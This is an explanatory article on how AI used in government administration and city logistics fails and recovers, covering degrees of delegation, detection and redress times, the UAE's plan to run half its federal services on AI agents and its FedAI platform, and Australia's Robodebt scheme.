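# AI in government administration and city logistics: how failures spread and how long recovery takes

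## What governments delegate to AI, and what counts as failure and recovery

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications, check claims for fraud, answer questions from the public, plan routes and time traffic signals. Nearly all rich countries now use AI in government, mostly in modest ways. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed its members for *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). Of the 36 countries that answered, 35 used AI in at least one area of government. The United States and Germany did not answer. Between the 2023 and 2025 editions of the survey, the share of countries using AI in public services rose from 67% to 75%. Officials use generative AI, which writes text or makes images, mostly to draft, search and summarise.

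Some governments go further and hand part of the decision to an AI system. Delegation means letting the system make a public decision, carry it out, or both, within limits that officials set.

### Three degrees of delegation

At the lowest level of delegation, the system only advises. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to detect likely fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* explains that the model flags requests as high-risk and human decision makers settle the outcome. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that staff rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, directly saving less than £5 million. A logistics equivalent (invented, like the other transport examples below) would be a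 program that warns a bus controller of roadworks on a route and suggests a diversion, which the controller can accept or reject.

Under sign-off, the system writes the decision and an official must approve it before it takes effect. In 2026 Nevada's employment agency was preparing to handle unemployment benefit appeals this way. A state referee would still hold the hearing, then a Google-run tool would review the evidence, check the relevant law and write a ruling for the referee to sign. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports officials' estimates that the tool would take five minutes to produce a ruling and human review would add 10 to 30 minutes, while a ruling without the tool takes between ten minutes and several hours. On those figures, the simplest appeals would take longer than before, and the time saved would come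 from complicated ones, where the referee also has most to check. The contract requires state workers to judge the tool correct nine times out of ten, so one ruling in ten could be wrong and the referee would have to catch it. For traffic signals, sign-off would mean that a program draws up new timings for a district overnight and an engineer approves them in the morning.

With automatic action, the system decides and acts without an official reviewing the case first. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, awards child benefit this way. It also automatically refuses social assistance when an applicant has not sent in bank statements and nothing else in the case requires human review. A traffic signal that lengthens its green phase whenever sensors detect a long queue also acts automatically.

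Kela allows automatic decisions only where the facts are beyond dispute, and it rules out machine learning for them. The most complete delegation of the three therefore uses the simplest technology. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that how far a system acts without its user is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is, so even a very capable system can need its user's approval before every step.

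Three degrees are a simplification, and engineers have used finer scales since Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) names that scale as the origin of the idea. Feng and colleagues use five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver level falls between sign-off and automatic action, because the system needs the user's approval only in risky situations specified in advance. An office could move from signing every ruling to signing only the flagged ones and still call both arrangements human approval.

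Human override is the power and practical ability of a person to stop, change or reverse what an AI system does. It is easiest when the system only gives advice, because an official can ignore the suggestion. When the system acts automatically, somebody has to notice a problem and then halt the system or undo what it has already done. Practical ability matters because staff can have full power to override a system and still be discouraged from using it. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* notes that some government systems require staff to write a justification whenever they go against the software's advice.

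### Kinds of system and how each tends to fail

The term "AI" covers very different kinds of systems. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic.

**Fixed rules** are conditions that programmers write out by hand, for example that a household below a certain income receives a certain sum. Several American states run benefit eligibility on such platforms, where failures typically came from coding errors or from rules that distorted the policy. A rule can also work exactly as written and still do harm. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses applicants who have been out of work for more than six months, which may exclude women on maternity leave. Such errors affect everyone who meets the condition in the same way until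 someone changes the code, but an expert can read the rule and find the fault. Whether fixed rules count as AI is disputed.

**Optimisation programs** have no class of their own in the typology, though the OECD lists "goal-driven optimisation" among the tasks of AI in government. These programs take a goal, such as using the fewest buses, and constraints, such as drivers' hours, and search for the best plan. They go wrong when the goal leaves out something that matters or the estimates behind the plan are off. Efficient plans also have little slack. If each stop takes one minute longer than planned, a bus with thirty stops finishes half an hour late and starts its next run late.

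**Predictive models** learn patterns from past cases and use them to score new ones. Rystrøm and colleagues call a model a glass box if an expert can follow its reasoning, and a black box otherwise. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which scores the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, is a glass box because auditors can see which facts raise a score, and by how much. Amazon's abandoned tool for screening job applicants was a black box. It had learned from ten years of résumés to mark down applications that mentioned women's colleges or sports, and it had no single rule that could be found and deleted. Both kinds of model tend to repeat the inequalities in their data, but with a black box, investigators have to discover this by testing how the model behaves.

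**Language models** belong to the general-purpose class. An outside company trains them on large amounts of text, and a public body adapts them to its own task. Their typical failure is a fluent but false answer. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built to help business owners follow regulations, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Asking a model to explain its answer is not a reliable check, because the explanation may not reflect how the model reached it. The public body also has limited control over the model, which the outside company may change.

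**AI agents** pursue a goal over several steps and act through software tools, for instance by filing a record or issuing a payment. Most are language models connected to such tools, though Rystrøm and colleagues also count autonomous vehicles. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot Bürokratt as an agent that can fetch information from public databases on its own initiative. An early mistake can affect every later step, and the agent may have changed records or moved money before anyone reads the result. Officials therefore have to monitor the process while it runs, because checking the finished output is too late. It is also hard to predict which tasks an agent will handle reliably.

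Real systems often mix these kinds. A fixed rule may, for example, stop a payment whenever a black-box model returns a high score.

### Wrong decisions and stoppages

All these systems can fail in two ways. In a wrong-decision failure, the system keeps running but produces wrong or unlawful decisions, as in Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme. In a stoppage, the system or something it needs stops working, so decisions or movements halt, as when a 2025 fire in Daejeon stopped 709 South Korean government systems.

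Stoppages are easy to notice because screens go blank or vehicles stand still, and work that arrives during the failure piles up into a backlog. Wrong decisions can be harder to notice because letters still go out, payments still arrive, and each recipient sees only one case. Checks that could reveal these errors are not widespread. In the OECD's 2026 survey, 11 of 36 countries audited AI systems after putting them into use, and 8 had a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about them.

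Wrong decisions can also lead to a stoppage, because officials who discover them may have to switch the system off. The service then stops unless they have a fallback, which is another way of delivering it, such as paper, telephone or a simpler program. Finland's Legal Register Centre uses a fallback in everyday work. According to its *Automated decision-making*, a case that does not meet the conditions for an automated decision goes to a human. That works when only a few cases need a human, but if the whole system stops, they all need one at once, and the staff who used to handle them may have moved to other duties.

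A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops everything that depends on it. If benefits, tax and permits all use the same login service, a fault in that service closes all three.

In a common-cause failure, several supposedly separate components fail together because they share a flaw, a supplier or an input. Three ministries might each buy an assistant from a different contractor and find that all three run on one company's language model. The OECD's 2026 survey suggests how this could happen, describing governments that rely on the same few commercial products, including Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT.

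### The four recovery times

A single failure can have several recovery times, depending on which events are used to measure them. In an invented example, an update to a city's housing-benefit software contains a mistake that makes it treat a one-off payment as monthly income, and the software cuts the benefit of 4,000 households. Fourteen months later, an adviser at a charity compares a dozen of the letters sent to these households, sees the pattern and convinces the department. Managers argue for two weeks before they switch the software off. A programmer corrects the rule, and the software is running again the next day. The last household gets its money back three years after that.

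| Time | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | From the start of the failure until those in charge recognise it | 14 months |
| Stopping time | From recognition until the harmful process halts | 2 weeks |
| Restoration time | From the moment the service stops, whether it broke or officials switched it off, until it works again | 1 day |
| Redress time | From the halt until officials have corrected the wrong decisions and repaid the people harmed | 3 years |

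Restoration took a day because it needed one correction in one place. Redress needed 4,000 corrections, and the program did not contain most of the necessary facts. Some tenants had moved away. Others had borrowed to pay the rent or had lost the flat, and no formula gives the value of a lost home. Officials had to trace people, recalculate the figures for each month and decide what the city owed for the consequences.

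The times needed for detection, restoration and redress also affect one another. Each month that an error goes undetected adds another month of wrong payments to correct, so late detection makes redress take longer. In a stoppage, detection may take minutes, and restoration is usually the main task. Redress can still follow, for instance when someone has lost a tenancy because a payment was late.

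### Why much of the evidence comes from older systems

Researchers have barely begun to study AI agents in government. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 of the most cited papers on AI in public administration from 2019 to 2025 and found none that examined an agentic system. Eleven examined general-purpose systems, and 50 gave too little detail to tell what kind of system they were about. The review's method favours papers that have had time to collect citations, so it may have missed newer work. Even so, tracing a failure from the first error to full recovery still means looking largely at simpler technology, such as a formula for calculating debts or a server room.

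Some of that evidence applies well to AI agents. Like any other program, an agent needs power, a network and a working login, so a fire in a data centre stops it too. To repay people whose benefits were wrongly cut, officials must search the same files and trace the same addresses whether a formula or an agent made the cut.

Language models differ from fixed rules in how errors arise and how they can be repaired. A programmer can read a fixed rule, correct it, and run the corrected version over old cases to list everyone the error affected. A language model has no such line to correct, and it may treat the same file differently on a second run, so even the list of people affected could be uncertain. Evidence about human checking also transfers poorly. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that findings about chatbots, where a person can review each answer, do not hold for agents that act across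 several systems without review at each step. Older cases are therefore a weak guide to how fast an agent's mistakes would spread, or how soon anyone would notice. Researchers often overlook such limits. In the review, 41% of papers drew at least one conclusion broader than the system they studied could support.

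## The United Arab Emirates' plan to run half of its government on AI agents

On 23 April 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven emirates in the Gulf, announced that it would move 50% of its federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, by April 2028. *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, gives the aim as agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". The plan covers the federal government, which has about 80,000 employees. Abu Dhabi, Dubai and other emirates also run their own services, and some emirates have gone further with agents than the federal ministries.

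### Who leads the plan and how it is phased

President Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed ordered the change, and the Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced it. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees the work. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, chairs the taskforce that carries it out. Each federal body also has its own team under its minister or head. These teams set targets and choose the indicators for assessing progress, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026).

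The work has five tracks: training, technology and data, internal operations such as finance and procurement, strategy, and public services. Services for citizens, residents and businesses are due to move first, along with a group of general public services. Wider use is supposed to follow assessments of the early agents' performance. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* describes four stages: assessing readiness, training staff, piloting agents and rolling them out fully. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court have each set a higher target of 75%.

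During the two years, the government will assess ministers and their directors general partly on how quickly they adopt the new way of working. For ordinary staff, training in AI agents counts towards promotion.

### What is running so far

The UAE launched its first federal agents in May 2026. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes agents that mostly help staff. One checks data for tax auditors, for example, and another finds information for employees who answer the public. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs was already running about 140 AI assistants, according to WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026). In September the Cabinet unveiled its own AI adviser, which The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) describes as 32 assistants that analyse policies and draft recommendations for ministers.

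Agents that complete a transaction themselves come mainly from individual emirates, judging by the examples in WAM's late-October survey, *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). The table classifies the systems by the three degrees of delegation, based on how these reports describe them.

| System | Who runs it | What it does | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
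| First four agents | Federal government | Help with procurement, tax audits, public enquiries and technical support | Mostly advice |
| Cabinet AI Advisor | Federal Cabinet | Reviews policies and laws, recommends decisions to ministers | Advice |
| TAMM AutoGov | Abu Dhabi | Renews certain licences and medical appointments before anyone asks | Automatic action |
| Ajman One assistant | Ajman | Renews trade licences, and first the tenancy contract if it has run out | Probably automatic action |

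The federal government plans to launch Mira, an assistant that will let people ask for services in their own words, in March 2027. Mira will start with work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

### What "50%" could mean

The target combines sectors, services and operations, and the published statements do not explain how to add them up. The choice of method could greatly change the result. Dubai's electricity and water authority, which is not a federal body, reported making 16 of its 21 services (76%) autonomous in under 90 days. Thirteen of the 16 were supported by a single system for reconciling payments. The share might have been very different if the authority had weighted its services by staff hours or number of customers.

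The official wording has also softened. In April the aim was autonomous execution and decision-making. In November, WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) described a move to "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures. Arabic statements use a term that translates literally as "assistive AI". In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the finance company Reem Finance, said that 50% is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, especially simple ones with many requests. He was more doubtful about full autonomy in complex areas.

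This vagueness extends beyond the UAE. Parazzoli and Monge (2026) argue in *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents* that governments are deploying agents faster than they are agreeing on what the word means. The distinction between an assistant and an agent matters a great deal for recovery. Officials can write letters themselves, though more slowly, if a drafting assistant stops working. But if an agent that issues permits stops, no permits are issued until it is restored or someone else takes over.

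Other targets are equally hard to check. In May the government wanted complex decisions made ten times faster and a 100% improvement in their accuracy. In its November strategy, it aims to cut the time for government operations by at least half and improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%. Without a published baseline error rate, nobody outside the government could tell whether it had met either accuracy target.

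### The case for delegation

Much of the time a public service takes is spent waiting between steps. Someone renewing a trade licence may have to find the right office, learn that the tenancy contract has expired, renew that at a different office and then come back. An agent can do these steps in sequence without sending the applicant away. Dubai's transport authority has developed a similar assistant that takes payment for outstanding fines and then renews the vehicle's registration in one conversation. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Mohammed Rashid bin Tuleiah, who leads the public-services track, says the real change is to move this work from the customer to the government. People who struggle with forms, or with the language they are written in, would gain most.

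Agents can also work at night. In The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid reviews plan for half of UAE government services* (2026), the Prime Minister describes a government that serves people around the clock. The UAE has pursued this since 2013, when it told departments to provide services at all hours through smartphones and websites. An application submitted online at midnight may still wait until morning for an official to read it, but an agent with the authority to decide can settle it that night.

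A third argument is consistency. Two officials can read the same rule differently, and an applicant refused by one may never learn that the other would have approved the request. In April, the UAE Cabinet adopted a common code for government services to replace differing practices across federal bodies, and shared software could apply such a code the same way everywhere. This argument is strongest for fixed rules, because a language model's answers can vary between runs.

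Al Gergawi wants 80,000 trained employees to have the productive capacity of 800,000. In the same speech, he cited studies that found productivity gains of more than 40% in some sectors. A 40% gain would give 80,000 people the output of 112,000, so his target goes far beyond the evidence he cited.

In other countries the pressure to use agents comes from shrinking workforces. PYMNTS, a business news site, presents agents as a response to staff shortages that leave governments unable to keep up with demand. Even critics see some merit in this argument. In *AI in Government*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders find that the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project in the United States, saved little and produced few successful examples of automation. Yet they think AI could usefully do a first review of the documents in disability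 claims. By their figures, 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for decisions on these claims. A fair comparison has to count the people harmed by the existing process as well as those whom an agent would wrongly refuse.

### Results from Virginia, Boston and the World Economic Forum

Independent measurements of what agents achieve in government are scarce. PYMNTS reports that Virginia had agentic AI scan its regulations, and credits the project with annual savings of more than $1.4 billion and a drop of almost 80% in the time taken to process permits, but it does not say who measured these results. Processing times could also have fallen without an agent deciding anything. If the scan found requirements that the state could drop, applicants would get permits sooner because they had less to prove. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence for letting agents make decisions until someone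 publishes which permits it covers and how their processing changed.

Boston's chief information officer uses an agent from the AI company Anthropic to analyse city data and inform policy. The agent's role is only advisory, and PYMNTS reports no measured effect.

The World Economic Forum assessed 70 government functions and judged half of them ready for agents now. It assessed how suitable the functions were, not how well agents had performed them. It rated managing appointments, validating documents and providing public information as the most suitable. Functions that look simple can still go wrong. New York's MyCity chatbot, for example, failed at providing public information.

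The UAE's figures mostly measure AI adoption. WAM reports that TAMM, Abu Dhabi's platform for public services, handles 95% of requests "using AI". This figure does not show how often an official reviewed the result, how much time the AI saved or how many decisions were wrong. The federal government also reported 92% customer satisfaction with priority services in September, but that figure comes from a review of digital services in general.

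### Objections and the supporters' replies

If an agent wrongly refuses someone a work permit, that person needs to know who made the decision and who can reverse it. The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government* lists accountability and human oversight among the plan's main risks. Officials say people remain in charge. The strategy track follows the principle "human leads, AI enables", according to WAM's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026), and a workshop in August covered ways to classify tasks. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC recommends sorting decisions in advance into those an agent may make alone, those a person must review and those only a person may make.

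Such a list would be a good answer if the government published it and kept to it. The August guide for designing services adds another safeguard by requiring an agent to get the customer's approval before it acts. This lets the customer catch a wrong address or vehicle, but the customer cannot check how the agent interpreted the law, and the approval step does not protect against an unjustified refusal. The government will judge ministers on adoption, which works against both safeguards, because a minister who sends more cases to human review or halts a faulty agent slows adoption. Counting wrong decisions and the time taken to correct them in the same assessment would reduce that conflict.

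Roushdy warns that older systems are still fragmented and that some departments have better data than others. Ranjan considers the country's computing infrastructure very strong and expects the difficulty to be redesigning policies and procedures. He says this will take multiple years, which is hard to reconcile with the two-year deadline. He also worries about bias in a population with many languages and cultures, and wants auditing to continue after a system goes into use.

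In April the Cabinet adopted policies that make digital records the official source and require departments to collect information once and share it. This should remove many contradictions between departments, but it also allows errors to spread further than they did in separate files. A wrong date of birth in a shared record can spoil every application that draws on it. Officials can correct the record once, but they still have to find and reopen the decisions that agents based on the error.

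Michael Karanicolas, a law professor at Dalhousie University, argues that when US agencies dismiss experienced officials and automate their work, they lose the people best able to notice the automation's mistakes (*Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation*, The Regulatory Review). He adds that if a court finds one decision unlawful because of a faulty AI component, years of decisions made the same way could be called into question. He therefore wants agencies to plan from the start how they will retire an AI system.

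The UAE's position is different, since its government is training its employees and Al Gergawi insists that agents do not replace people. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who chairs the board of the country's AI university, says that success depends on human competence and sound judgement, according to Zawya's *UAE Government announces strategic knowledge partnership with Mohamed bin Zayed University*. This addresses the fear of mass dismissals but does less to preserve expertise, because people can keep their jobs and still lose their skills. An official who has supervised a permit agent for two years may no longer be quick at processing permits by hand, and the government's announced training is in using agents.

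### FedAI: one platform for many ministries

The Cabinet approved FedAI, a national platform, on 25 November 2026. Federal bodies will use it to develop and run their AI agents, share them with one another and reach outside suppliers' models. Its National AI Gateway gives them a single secure point of access.

Two days later the government announced the first 17 partners. The official list, in WAM's *بحضور حمدان بن محمد.. حكومة الإمارات تعلن الدفعة الأولى من شركاء منظومة*, includes the Emirati technology group G42, the telecoms companies Etisalat and du, five American companies (Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle and IBM) and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. The other eight are Inception42, Presight, Core42, Moro Hub, SAAL, Open Innovation, Arabic.AI and EDC.

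A shared platform lets one security team fix a weakness once for everybody, whereas forty separate teams would each have to learn of it and act. It also gives staff an approved alternative to AI tools they find on the internet, which is one of the government's stated reasons for building it. Small federal bodies could use agents that they could not afford to develop alone.

A shared platform can be more reliable on average than separate systems and still need a much larger fallback. In an invented example, 40 federal bodies run separate systems, each of which is down for one day a year. Together they lose 40 days of service a year, usually one body at a time. If they instead shared a platform that was down for one day every five years, the average loss would fall to 8 days of service a year, but all 40 bodies would lose service on the same day. Neighbouring offices can lend staff to one body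 in trouble, and a telephone centre can absorb its callers, but neither can do so for 40 bodies at once.

Wrong decisions can spread through the platform too. If one ministry shares an agent that misreads a type of certificate, every ministry that adopts it gets the same fault. An update can also introduce a shared fault into agents that had been working properly. But a central team that sees complaints from several ministries may recognise the pattern sooner, and can correct all the copies together.

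How much a gateway failure would disrupt the ministries depends partly on what the gateway does. WAM's English description of a single access point could mean that every request from an agent to a model passes through the gateway. If so, it is a single point of failure for agents in daily use. The Arabic accounts, including Emarat Al Youm's *بحضور حمدان بن محمد.. إعلان الدفعة الأولى من شركاء منظومة الذكاء المساعد*, describe something closer to a catalogue where departments look up approved suppliers, products and technical requirements. Losing a catalogue for a day would delay new projects but leave existing agents running. It is unclear from the public descriptions which account is right, or whether the gateway does both.

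Having 17 partners protects the government only if one can take over from another, and some of them depend on each other. WAM's *Inception42, Microsoft move agentic AI from pilots to government, enterprise operations* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Inception42's software builds an agent, Core42's infrastructure serves the model and employees use the agent inside Microsoft 365 Copilot. A fault at any of these three partners could stop the agent. Whether FedAI will use this arrangement is not public. Even where suppliers are independent, a ministry could switch quickly only if it had already tested its agent on the second supplier's model, since another model may respond differently to the same instructions.

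Supporters answer the worry about dependence with sovereign hosting, which means running AI on infrastructure under the country's own control. The November strategy aims to have at least 90% of agentic models and systems on secure government infrastructure. FedAI can host open models, whose files the government can keep and run itself, so the developer cannot switch off a copy that the UAE already runs. The protection may be narrower with commercial services. Core42 sells a sovereign cloud to more than 47 Abu Dhabi government bodies, and Khaleej Times' *UAE pushes sovereign AI as regulated sectors accelerate adoption* (2026) reports that this cloud runs on Microsoft Azure services with local controls over data and security. Those controls help keep data in the country, but the underlying service still comes from Microsoft. Fires, power cuts and bad updates can also still happen, whoever owns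 the infrastructure.

The government will also depend on its FedAI partners for training. WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026) lists nine companies that will train federal employees. Seven of them are also FedAI partners. This is practical while the platform works, but it gives the government fewer independent people to ask when one of those companies' products fails.

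### What the public documents say about fallback

The clearest provision is in the service design guide that the National Committee for Agentic AI issued in August. According to WAM's *اللجنة الوطنية للذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد تطلق دليلاً موحداً لتصميم خدمات حكومية*, the guide covers exceptional cases and technical breakdowns. An agent that cannot finish a request should pass it to a specialist employee with the full details and the steps already completed, so that the customer doesn't have to explain everything again. Customers can also ask questions, correct mistakes or object. In October the government added a laboratory that tests services before launch.

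The handover suits a single difficult case but is less suited to an outage of the whole platform, because the case details and the record of completed steps may be stored on the system that has stopped, where the employee could not open them. Ministries could avoid this by keeping a current copy of open cases on a system that does not depend on FedAI, but the published accounts of the guide contain no such requirement.

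The announcements of FedAI and its partners do not mention outages. They set no maximum time for restoring service and name nobody with the authority to shut the platform down. The Cabinet approved FedAI and a National Cyber Crisis Management Framework at the same meeting. The framework may cover some of these points, but WAM's report gives only its title. The announcements also do not state whether existing websites, telephone lines and counters will stay open once Mira launches, or how many employees each ministry will keep free to handle cases by hand. If an agent normally passes 2% of requests to staff, they would have to handle fifty times as many requests during an outage.

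## Robodebt: Australia's automated welfare debts

Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government used to claim money back from current and former welfare recipients. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and was a wrong-decision failure, because the debts had no legal basis. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved a first settlement with the people affected.

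### How income averaging created debts

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Someone with irregular work might be due the full amount in one fortnight and nothing in the next, so recipients had to report their earnings every two weeks. Robodebt compared those reports with tax records, which often covered a much longer period. It worked in five steps:

1. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, obtained the income that employers had reported to the Australian Taxation Office.
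2. The software divided this income evenly across the fortnights of the period under review.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. Where the comparison pointed to an overpayment, it sent a letter telling the person to confirm or correct the income by a deadline.
5. If no reply came, or the reply did not explain the difference, the software treated the average as the person's real income, recalculated the benefit and sent a debt notice.

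In an invented example with simplified benefit rules, Mia works in a warehouse from July to December. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight, a total of A$26,000, and claims no benefit. After the job ends, she correctly reports no earnings for 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of A$500 each fortnight. The rules reduce the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight. Australia's tax year runs from July to June, and Mia's employer reports only her total earnings for the year.

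| January to June | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to A$6,435, almost everything Mia had received. Averaging assigned half her wages to months when she earned nothing. It also halved her income for the months when she worked, but she claimed nothing then, so this did not offset the first error. The average is correct for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Students' incomes were especially likely to differ from it because the academic year does not match the tax year, according to an analysis on Austaxpolicy.

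The calculation used no machine learning. The later public inquiry described it as a system of business rules that was "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. More advanced technology would not have corrected the basic mistake of treating average income as actual income. A language model instructed to do the same would also have charged Mia, however well it read her file.

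### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

Centrelink had used tax data to look for overpayments for years before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints an overview of the older practice by the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. Each year, staff selected the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to provide more exact pay information. The computer match had been only advisory, but under Robodebt it triggered automatic action, and by late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notifications a week.

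The department expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and those savings depended on using few staff. It planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years. But a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and the older reviews had probably found most of the money owed for those years.

Recipients now had to disprove the debt. Some had to find payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months, and some employers had closed. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. It sent many letters to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked.

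In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the designers could have foreseen that averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 recipients, had debts based on averaging. Some of them had replied to the letter, which asked them to confirm their employer and their earnings for the period. Many confirmed the earnings because the total was right, but nobody had warned them that the software would then spread that total across the whole period.

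The online system also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice when an employer's name was written in two different ways. The department had launched it nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot or testing the screens with users.

Collection was hard to escape because the government deducted money from current benefits, took tax refunds and hired debt collectors. SBS News' *$548.5 million* describes the case of Felicity Button, who had received student support while training as a nurse. She questioned her debt after a letter in September 2016 and, after nearly a year of correspondence, went onto a payment plan of A$20 a week. In September 2017 her card failed at a doctor's appointment for her baby because a debt collector had taken A$11,571 from her account.

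An AI agent could reduce some of this burden by reading payslips or contacting employers itself. But the most damaging rule was for people who did not reply, and officials have to choose such a rule whatever software they use. Officers used to ask the employer when someone did not reply, but Robodebt used the person's average income instead.

### The warnings and why they failed

The first warning came before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A policy adviser there also warned that averaging could produce the wrong amount. In February 2015, a document for ministers said that the plan would need new legislation. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the proposal prepared for the Cabinet by 3 March no longer mentioned averaging. The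 Cabinet approved this proposal, which said that no legislation was necessary and, falsely, that the method of assessing income would not change.

Public criticism grew soon after the national launch. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister about the inaccurate debts and the penalties. Newspapers and social media carried many reports of wrong demands, and some reports of the suicide of a young man. The Commission considered that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the beginning of 2017. Ministers defended the scheme and kept saying that nothing had changed. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved the second settlement, quotes the Commission's finding that the minister in charge had abused his power by using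 information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017. The Department of Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion that supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law or past case. The department handed over the 2014 advice only when the Ombudsman pressed for it, and included an untrue account of how the plan had since changed. The national anti-corruption body later found that two senior officials had acted corruptly, one by misleading the Ombudsman and the other by misleading the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the anti-corruption body did not refer either for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. It cleared the other four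 people whom the Commission had referred to it.

A tribunal that reviews government decisions also rejected averaging, in about 29 cases up to 30 May 2017. Each ruling helped the person who brought the case, but the government kept using the method for everyone else. Murphy writes that it should have followed the rulings or appealed to a court, which could have settled the question for all the debts. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends setting up a system to bring tribunal cases that raise important legal issues to senior officials, and publishing such decisions.

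Lawyers had objected before the software calculated anything, and managers who wanted the savings kept that objection from the people who could have acted on it. These failures differ from officials' tendency to trust a computer's advice too readily, which researchers have studied. Better monitoring of the software would have shown more wrong debts, but the government already had plenty of evidence by early 2017.

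How much individual officials knew was long disputed. In 2021, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up". The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, many of which the victims' lawyers had not seen. Beach thought the case for deliberate or reckless misconduct was stronger for the years from 2017, but the second settlement meant that no trial tested it.

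### From detection to redress

| Recovery time | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | July 2015 to early 2017 | About 18 months |
| Stopping time | Early 2017 to November 2019 | Nearly 3 years |
| Restoration time | Does not apply, because benefits kept being paid | None |
| Redress time | November 2019 to mid-2028, as expected | More than 8 years |

The detection date is a matter of judgement. If the flaw was detected when the government admitted it in November 2019, detection took more than four years and stopping the scheme took almost no time. But officials knew of the flaw before the scheme began if the first legal warning counts as detection. The table uses early 2017 because of the Commission's finding and because the wrong debts were public knowledge by then. On any of these dates, the government could have spared many people by suspending new averaged debts while it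 settled the legal question.

Court action ended the scheme. On 19 November 2019 the law firm Gordon Legal started a class action. Eight days later, in a separate test case, *Amato*, the government accepted a court declaration that a debt based on averaging was invalid. That same month it stopped using averaging as the only basis for a debt.

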